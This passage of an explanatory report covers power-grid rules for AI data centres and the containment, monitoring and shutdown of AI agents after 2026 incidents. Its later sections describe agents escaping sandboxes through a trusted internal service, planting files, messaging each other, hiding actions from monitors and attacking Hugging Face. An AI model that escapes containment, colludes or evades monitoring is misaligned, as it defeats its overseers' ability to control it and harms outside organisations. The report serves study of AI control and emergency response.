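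This is good evidence that the method works on a small scale. At 400 watts per chip, the whole cluster would draw about 100 kW, so the cut was about 25 kW, as much as 21 average homes use. Ten of the 15 researchers worked for Emerald AI. The team measured the chips' power, not the building's, and had studied each job's behaviour in advance, which a cloud company cannot always do with a customer's work. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), from Emerald AI and several partners, reports rapid and sustained cuts on a 130 kW cluster, but a 1 GW campus is more than 7,000 times larger.

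The mix of work matters at least as much as the size. In one of the four mixes in Phoenix, 14 of the 32 servers ran jobs that could not slow down. If all servers draw the same power, the other 18 have to cut theirs by 44% to reduce the total by 25%. At a site where 80% of the work cannot slow down, pausing everything else would reduce power use by only 20%.

Operators of chatbots and other live services have a strong objection to letting a site throttle their work. Colangelo and colleagues accept that customers who need fast or uninterrupted answers may refuse. They suggest moving such work to a data centre elsewhere, though they had not yet tested this, and offering customers cheaper or more plentiful computing in return for flexibility.

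The cost of lost computing is a weaker objection. Suppose a 1 GW campus has 500,000 chips, each earning $1 an hour. Losing a quarter of their work for 200 hours a year would cost $25 million. If flexibility got the campus connected a year earlier, the chips would earn about $4.4 billion that year. An owner who already has a connection gains much less and would probably want payment.

### How much new load flexibility could make room for

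Utilities build for the busiest hours of the year, so much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. Researchers at Duke University used this idle capacity to estimate how much new load the American grid could take if the new users accepted brief cuts in power. Colangelo and colleagues put the potential at up to 100 GW if new data centres cut their power by roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year.

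They describe 200 hours a year as far less than 1% of the time, but it is 2.3%. The lost energy would still be small, about 0.6% of what the data centres would otherwise use. The bigger problem is that data centres with a demand of 100 GW would still draw 75 GW after a 25% cut. The grid would need that much spare capacity in its busiest hour, or the data centres would have to cut their demand much more deeply for a few hours.

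A national total also doesn't show local limits. Spare capacity in one state can't supply another if the lines between them are full, and some of the capacity that looks idle in spring and autumn is out of service for maintenance. PJM had this problem in October 2026, when unusually warm weather coincided with planned outages, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. The Duke estimate is a good reason to try flexible connections, but a utility can't use it to plan a particular site.

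Data centres can also switch to their own generators, which relieves the grid without slowing any jobs. In the October shortage, a federal emergency order let PJM use backup generators as a last resort before declaring the highest level of emergency. The government estimated that the country had more than 35 GW of unused backup generation. One drawback is that people living nearby breathe the diesel exhaust.

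American law complicates efforts to require flexibility. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity and transmission between states, while the states regulate sales to customers. On 9 October, FERC approved PJM's plan for a registry of customers of 50 MW or more. It rejected a related plan that would have let large customers connect without bringing new generation if they accepted cuts to their power supply before an emergency. According to T&D World, FERC found that the rejected plan would intrude on the states' authority over retail rates and appeared to discriminate against large customers.

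In June, FERC asked six grid operators to consider flexible service for customers who can reduce their power use on request. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that the operators' proposals use similar tools but differ by region on cost and curtailment. A developer may therefore face quite different demands for the same data centre depending on the region.

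### Staying connected through a voltage dip

Flexible demand helps only when operators have time to plan. A load loss like Virginia's happens within seconds, so the remedy must already be built into the equipment. Ride-through is the ability of equipment to stay connected during a short voltage or frequency disturbance. Ride-through rules typically set how long equipment must tolerate a voltage or frequency disturbance of a given size. For example, equipment must tolerate a shallow voltage dip for much longer than a deep one.

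Data-centre owners set tighter limits because computers tolerate only short or shallow dips in voltage. Under the ITIC curve, a common guideline in the computer industry, equipment should survive a complete loss of voltage for 20 milliseconds, or a drop to 70% of normal for half a second. The dips in Virginia in July 2024 went beyond these limits, so computers without a UPS could have crashed. Owners therefore have good reason to switch to batteries early, and they pay nothing for the disturbance caused when hundreds of them do so.

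Batteries can in principle meet the needs of both site owners and grid operators. They can protect the computers during a voltage dip, provided the site draws power from the grid again as soon as the voltage recovers.

On 16 November 2026, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve ride-through requirements for computing sites of 50 MW or more, effective 16 January 2027. New sites would have to show that they comply before they connect. Existing sites would have a year to comply, counted from that date or from the start of commercial operation, whichever is later. PJM says the requirements would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them. This is plausible, but PJM is assessing its own proposal.

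PJM is acting partly because FERC told it to. In June, a month before PJM's largest load loss, FERC expressed concern that PJM's rules did not require ride-through or limit how fast a large customer may change its demand. PJM (2026) lists other organisations that have advanced their own standards, including ERCOT, the Midwestern grid operator MISO, and the utilities Dominion and American Electric Power.

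### From alerts to binding standards

NERC's first steps required nothing of data-centre owners. Its Level 2 alert of September 2025 told the companies that plan and run the grid to assess how well prepared they were, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. In March 2026 a NERC working group concluded that the existing standards could not deal with the risks from large loads. On 1 May NERC published a voluntary guideline that also addressed data centres and equipment makers.

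The Level 3 alert came three days later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) lists seven actions for grid companies. These include studying the stability of areas with large computing loads at least once a year, testing new sites before they start operating, installing instruments that record faults, improving communication with the sites, and making changes on the grid so that a fault cleared in the normal way causes no loss of load. The last action will be hard for a utility to carry out alone, because the data centre controls the settings that disconnect the load.

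FERC turned NERC's plans into legal obligations on 16 July 2026, six days before the load loss in Virginia. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) requires NERC to submit a first set of standards by 31 December. FERC expects rules for registering the companies behind computing loads by the same date, and wants a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. NERC had already proposed this schedule, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable gives. Registration is needed because NERC can enforce its standards only against registered companies, and until now regulators have mostly treated data-centre owners as ordinary customers.

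In August, NERC (2026) invited comments on three draft standards covering connection studies and modelling data, operating data and communication, and the coordination of protective settings along with the recording of disturbances. These should help engineers find mismatches like the one Savalia suspects in Virginia, between the counters in data centres and the way utilities reconnect a line. However, Utility Dive reports, citing PJM, that NERC will not set minimum ride-through limits until sometime in 2027.

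In April, NERC proposed to register sites with a total load of at least 20 MW and a connection of at least 60,000 volts. By October, the draft standards applied only to sites with at least 50 MW and 100,000 volts, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. The higher thresholds spare smaller owners the cost of compliance and let NERC concentrate on the largest sites, but they leave more load outside the rules.

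The drafts passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC then submitted a proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's board normally adopts a standard before FERC receives it, so the board has probably adopted the first set. Those standards become enforceable only after FERC approves them, and companies usually then get time to comply.

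### Texas and the European Union

Texas can go further than PJM on emergency cuts because its grid lies mostly within the state, which sets the rules for its own electricity market. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, covers customers of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets grid companies cut their demand in an emergency severe enough for rolling blackouts, so homes and hospitals don't have to bear the whole cut. The law deals with power shortages, which develop over minutes or hours, and would not stop a sudden load loss.

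On 3 August 2026, the governor of Texas also ordered regulators and ERCOT to verify every data centre waiting for a connection before any more could proceed. *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals* (Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026) describes this as a "comprehensive verification and audit". The audit could improve the demand forecasts that utilities build for by removing duplicate and speculative requests. However, it also delays developers whose projects are sound and does nothing about data centres that are already running.

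The European Union relies mainly on disclosure. Since 2024 it has required data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report annually on their energy and water use, waste heat and share of renewable energy. These reports could fill some gaps in outside estimates of consumption, but annual totals don't show how a site behaves during a voltage dip or how fast its load rises and falls during training.

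### Failures the rules leave out

Power swings from training are the largest gap in the rules. A data centre could stay connected through every voltage dip and still disturb the grid by changing its demand too fast or at the wrong frequency. PJM says it will work on limits for how fast demand can change later, so for now its smoothing requirements depend on what owners agree to when they connect. A limit in megawatts per minute would also miss small, rapid oscillations like those that caused flicker in Virginia in 2022 and 2023. Regulators would need a separate limit for swings near the grid's natural frequencies.

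PJM's September proposal requires sites to stay connected only during faults that protective equipment clears normally. In the West Texas loss of December 2022, a failed breaker prolonged the fault. Many data centres could comply with such a rule and still disconnect together during a fault like that. Requiring them to tolerate much longer faults would cost more, and grid operators may reasonably prefer to plan for an occasional loss.

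Size thresholds leave out smaller sites even when their combined load is large. Eighty data centres of 49 MW each would together draw 3,920 MW, slightly more than the load PJM lost in July, but PJM's rule would cover none of them. Utilities can set their own conditions for such sites, but only if they know which ones react to the same dip.

Existing data centres would not have to comply before January 2028 even if FERC accepts PJM's dates. PJM already serves around 10 GW of large computing load and expects up to 30 GW more by 2030. Until the older sites change their settings, its operators must always have enough flexible generation running to absorb another loss of several thousand megawatts. They will then have to check that the changes work, but testing sites one at a time cannot reproduce a fault that affects dozens at once.

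## Isolation, shut-off and recovery after an escape

Ride-through rules apply to a data centre's equipment whatever software it runs, so they do not contain an AI agent. In 2026 developers strengthened their sandboxes, monitoring and shut-off procedures, mostly after agents had escaped. Measures for dealing with a system that keeps running on other people's hardware are still proposals.

### What each barrier prevents

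A network limit controls which computers an agent can contact, so it can stop attacks on outsiders and the theft of model weights. Limits on credentials control what the agent may do on the machines it reaches. For example, an agent without an administrator's password may be able to read a database but not delete it. Limits on computing time and memory cap how long an agent can run and how much capacity it can use, but they can't stop a single quick, harmful command. Hardware isolation gives the agent its own machine, so breaking out of the software that contains it doesn't expose other people's work.

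All of these are in everyday use, but their strength varies a lot. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder, describes a public scale for rating them from 0 to 4. At level 1, the agent can ignore the limit. At level 4, the protected thing, such as a password, doesn't exist inside the sandbox, so the agent can't steal it. The project behind the scale has rated 26 products, mostly from their documentation and without hands-on tests.

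An agent can get past good network controls through a trusted service that has outside access. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes. The controls had to allow that service's traffic, so they also allowed any traffic an agent could make it send.

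The service also carried material inwards. OpenAI found that an agent had planted its own file there under the name of a trusted program. No other job ran the file, but the service could have delivered it to any job that requested that program. Many sandboxes also used the same credential for the service, so agents could leave each other messages without exploiting any flaw.

OpenAI has since removed the service from these sandboxes and tested its new barriers by having teams of agents attack them. Agents still escaped and reached the live internet through wrong settings and previously unknown software flaws, according to the company, as quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these problems and says it found no easy way for agents to escape undetected by its monitors.

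Outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

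### The case for pulling the cable

After the July attack, several experts called for more drastic measures. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew, in *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, that such tests belong on a system completely separated from the internet. In *What went wrong*, Gold quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who suggested that companies might have to fly engineers to a data centre to plug into its network on site. She also wanted a way to cut a model's network access by hand during risky tests.

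Physical disconnection would have prevented both the attack on Hugging Face and the incidents in Irregular's tests, because the agents could not have sent anything to a real company. Its main advantage over a software filter is that it also protects against undiscovered flaws.

The drawbacks of disconnection depend on the work. A disconnected test needs its own copy of the model and enough chips to run it, because the agent can't call a model elsewhere. Staff have to load all the necessary software in advance, since a missing tool may make the task impossible, and they need a way to carry the results out. These requirements seem reasonable for a hacking test with the safeguards off, because the targets are fictional and the testers know most of the tools beforehand. But disconnecting an agent that is being trained to browse the web or install software would remove much of what it is supposed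 to practise on.

Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen less complete separation. Anthropic now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, except for a connection to the model, and to store the password for that connection outside the sandbox. Testers should check these settings before every evaluation and confirm that the task is solvable. They should also let the model try to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training its most advanced models in October, which suggests that at least some of this training doesn't need internet access.

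### Who notices an escape

Outsiders and their automated systems often detected the 2026 incidents before the developer understood them. Alibaba Cloud's firewall gave the first warning about ROME, and Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems. Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public registry, which removed it automatically after about an hour.

OpenAI's own tools raised alarms on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but only the last led the company to discover the attack. Neither company could see the whole incident. Hugging Face's records contained the name of an OpenAI machine, while OpenAI later found stolen Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that its agents had used for storage. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when they compared their evidence.

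Cloud providers are well placed to notice unusual network traffic or a customer who suddenly rents many servers. They have more trouble judging whether this activity is legitimate, because a customer's own agents may behave much like intruders. In July, OpenAI's agents worked from a computer that one of Modal's customers was renting, without breaking into Modal's platform.

Electricity meters probably would not have detected any of these cases, because the agents ran on chips that their developers were already using. A meter is more useful where equipment should be idle. If a rack that normally draws 20 kW at night starts drawing 100 kW, its owner has good reason to check the job records. But on a 100 MW site, the extra 80 kW is less than 0.1% of the total, so only a meter on the rack itself would show it clearly. Using meters this way to catch an escaped AI is untested.

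Developers now rely more on software that monitors their agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors check every piece of text a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

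A response within an hour could have cut short the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. It would have been too slow to stop Mythos 5's package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Both companies use their systems in live operation, but a monitor can stop only what it detects.

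Monitoring also takes power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. If electricity use rises in proportion, monitoring 100 MW of AI work would take another 20 MW.

Nobody performs these checks on a model that a stranger has downloaded and runs privately. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommend that governments help by tracking computing resources and sharing information. This could reveal a large group of rented servers, but it would probably miss a few privately owned machines.

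### Stopping the agents

A developer can end an agent's job, withdraw its credentials, disconnect its network or turn off its servers. OpenAI used most of these methods in July. On 20 July, it ended the active tests, blocked ExploitGym from running again and initially blocked all outgoing connections from its research sandboxes. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every job using the research model's family and locked away the weights. Six days later, they found one more version still handling a little traffic, which shows that a company can miss a copy of a model on its own machines even when nobody is hiding it.

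Turning off a whole data centre is more complicated, because batteries and diesel generators keep the computers running if a utility cuts the supply, as they did in Virginia. Staff therefore have to shut down the servers or disconnect both the utility supply and the backup power.

A sudden shutdown can also disturb the grid. Switching off Virginia's two largest data-centre clusters at once could remove far more load than PJM lost in July. Cutting the network connections first would isolate the agents without this risk, and operators could then reduce the power gradually. The agents could still damage anything inside the building until their servers stopped.

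In the 2026 incidents, the companies or institutes running the agents decided when to stop them, while victims could only block the agents' access. Government authority to shut down an AI system is much less clear. Texas can cut off large data centres in an emergency, but its law was written for power shortages.

A TechRadar article proposes dividing responsibility as the American nuclear power industry does. Automatic controls would act first, safety officers at each AI company could then order a manual shutdown, and a central body would mainly audit both. This makes sense for speed, but it leaves the decision with companies that lose money when they shut their systems down. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes also letting national regulators order emergency shutdowns across several sectors. Neither arrangement has had a real trial.

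### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused its leading models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

These measures didn't prevent another escape. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed it 11 days later, on 1 October.

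Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began searching its records for escapes. It soon restarted its internal evaluations with new safeguards, and by 31 August it had also resumed the ones run by outside testers. It paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review at the end of August.

The pauses show that a company can halt its own models and accept the delay. But they were voluntary, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. They also don't show whether a company could stop a model that was trying to keep running, because the agents in these incidents were mostly trying to finish a task.

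### Cleaning up afterwards

Removing an intruder's accounts doesn't keep it out if it can create new ones. OpenAI's agents had obtained a key that let them issue themselves new administrator credentials, so the company began rebuilding the affected systems. It also moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and removed the copies it found elsewhere.

The model may also need repair. The agents that set up the July message board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while an earlier board and unintended internet access were available. Training may therefore have taught the model to look for both. Developers can return to a version saved before the problem began. Anthropic did this in February, when it discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after noticing signs of cheating, although there was no escape in that case.

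Recovery is harder once agents have reached other people's hardware. OpenAI could warn more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, but each had to check and repair its own systems. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI might leave dormant copies on many devices and restart them when the authorities relaxed their restrictions. He suggests bringing computers back in a limited "safe mode" until experts confirm that the threat is gone. In the worst case, people might have to replace the equipment. No known case has required this, and nobody has shown how to prove that no hidden copies remain.

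### Options against a worldwide rogue AI

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined what the United States could do quickly and alone if an AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity. The study, written for RAND, an American research organisation, covers nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet and releasing defensive AI. All are hypothetical, and Vermeer assessed them by reasoning from existing technical research. The table lists his three ways of shutting down the internet separately.

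| Option | Possible reach | Collateral damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions | About 100,000 km² of strong effects per explosion | Ruined power and communications, possible nuclear retaliation | Buildings shield much of the equipment |
| Withdrawing the internet's main routes | Nearly the whole internet | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and infrastructure | Most of the necessary network operators are probably outside the United States |
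| Shutting down the internet's central address directory | Most websites after about a day | Similar disruption | An AI could use numerical addresses instead |
| Disconnecting major exchanges and undersea cables | Most traffic, but never all of it | Similar disruption, with some regions cut off | Satellites and private links remain |
| Defensive AI | Any system it can enter | Unpredictable, and people might lose control of it | A rogue AI might defeat it |

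Vermeer calculates that it would take about 150 nuclear explosions for electromagnetic pulses to have strong effects over a tenth of the world's land. Even then, a metal-clad building without windows could weaken the pulse tenfold, so many data centres might survive while the power grid outside failed. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack. A few well-aimed explosions could cover known data centres, but cutting the power to those data centres would do much less harm.

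An internet shutdown would slow an AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate, but it would not remove them, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet. A capable AI can store numeric internet addresses itself, so it would not need the central address directory, which exists mainly so that people don't have to remember the numbers. The directory looks like the easiest target for a shutdown because nine of its 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States.

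Vermeer considers defensive AI relatively more likely to work, though highly speculative. One version would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would find the rogue AI and delete it. People would have to restrict this second version to keep control of it, which might make it too weak to win. But its owners could give it whole data centres, an important advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal its computing power.

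Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable and that prevention matters most. His pessimism applies to an AI that has already spread worldwide. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which could work against a very large model that needs several connected servers to run.

### Planning for an emergency

Governments have started to plan for less extreme cases. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) made loss of control one of three scenarios for testing how well the American government could detect and respond to AI threats. A year later, Somani and colleagues still found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. China's February 2025 national plan listed AI security as a potential emergency, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic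 AI Risk* (2025).

Gruetzemacher proposes different responses for accidents and for hostile systems. If many AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers would separate them, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. Against an AI that resists control, officials would escalate from isolating one system, to shutting down networks and data centres, to cutting off power across whole regions. They would keep each measure in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone. He acknowledges that regional power cuts could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

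He thinks companies could install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, and that a damaged breaker should disconnect by default. This rule is sound for a network connection, but applying it to the power supply of many data centres could cause the kind of simultaneous load loss that has already occurred in Virginia, so grid operators would need to help design it.

Officials have rehearsed some of the decisions. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who was responsible emerged as a key need. The Hugging Face attack supports this, since it took a week to link it to OpenAI. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands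 and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. Such exercises can expose confusion about who decides, but not whether a shutdown would work.

### Legal duties

Loss of control now appears in American and European rules, although Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that policymakers lack a shared understanding of the term.

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists loss of control among the risks to assess. The code gives them five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including one where a model copies out its own weights.

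Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. One clause counts loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, so that clause would not cover the Hugging Face attack. Another covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days.

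These deadlines start only when a company discovers or recognises an incident, and OpenAI took 12 days to discover its agents' role in July. OpenAI has asked California to extend its law to make developers monitor their most advanced models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, when most of the known escapes took place.
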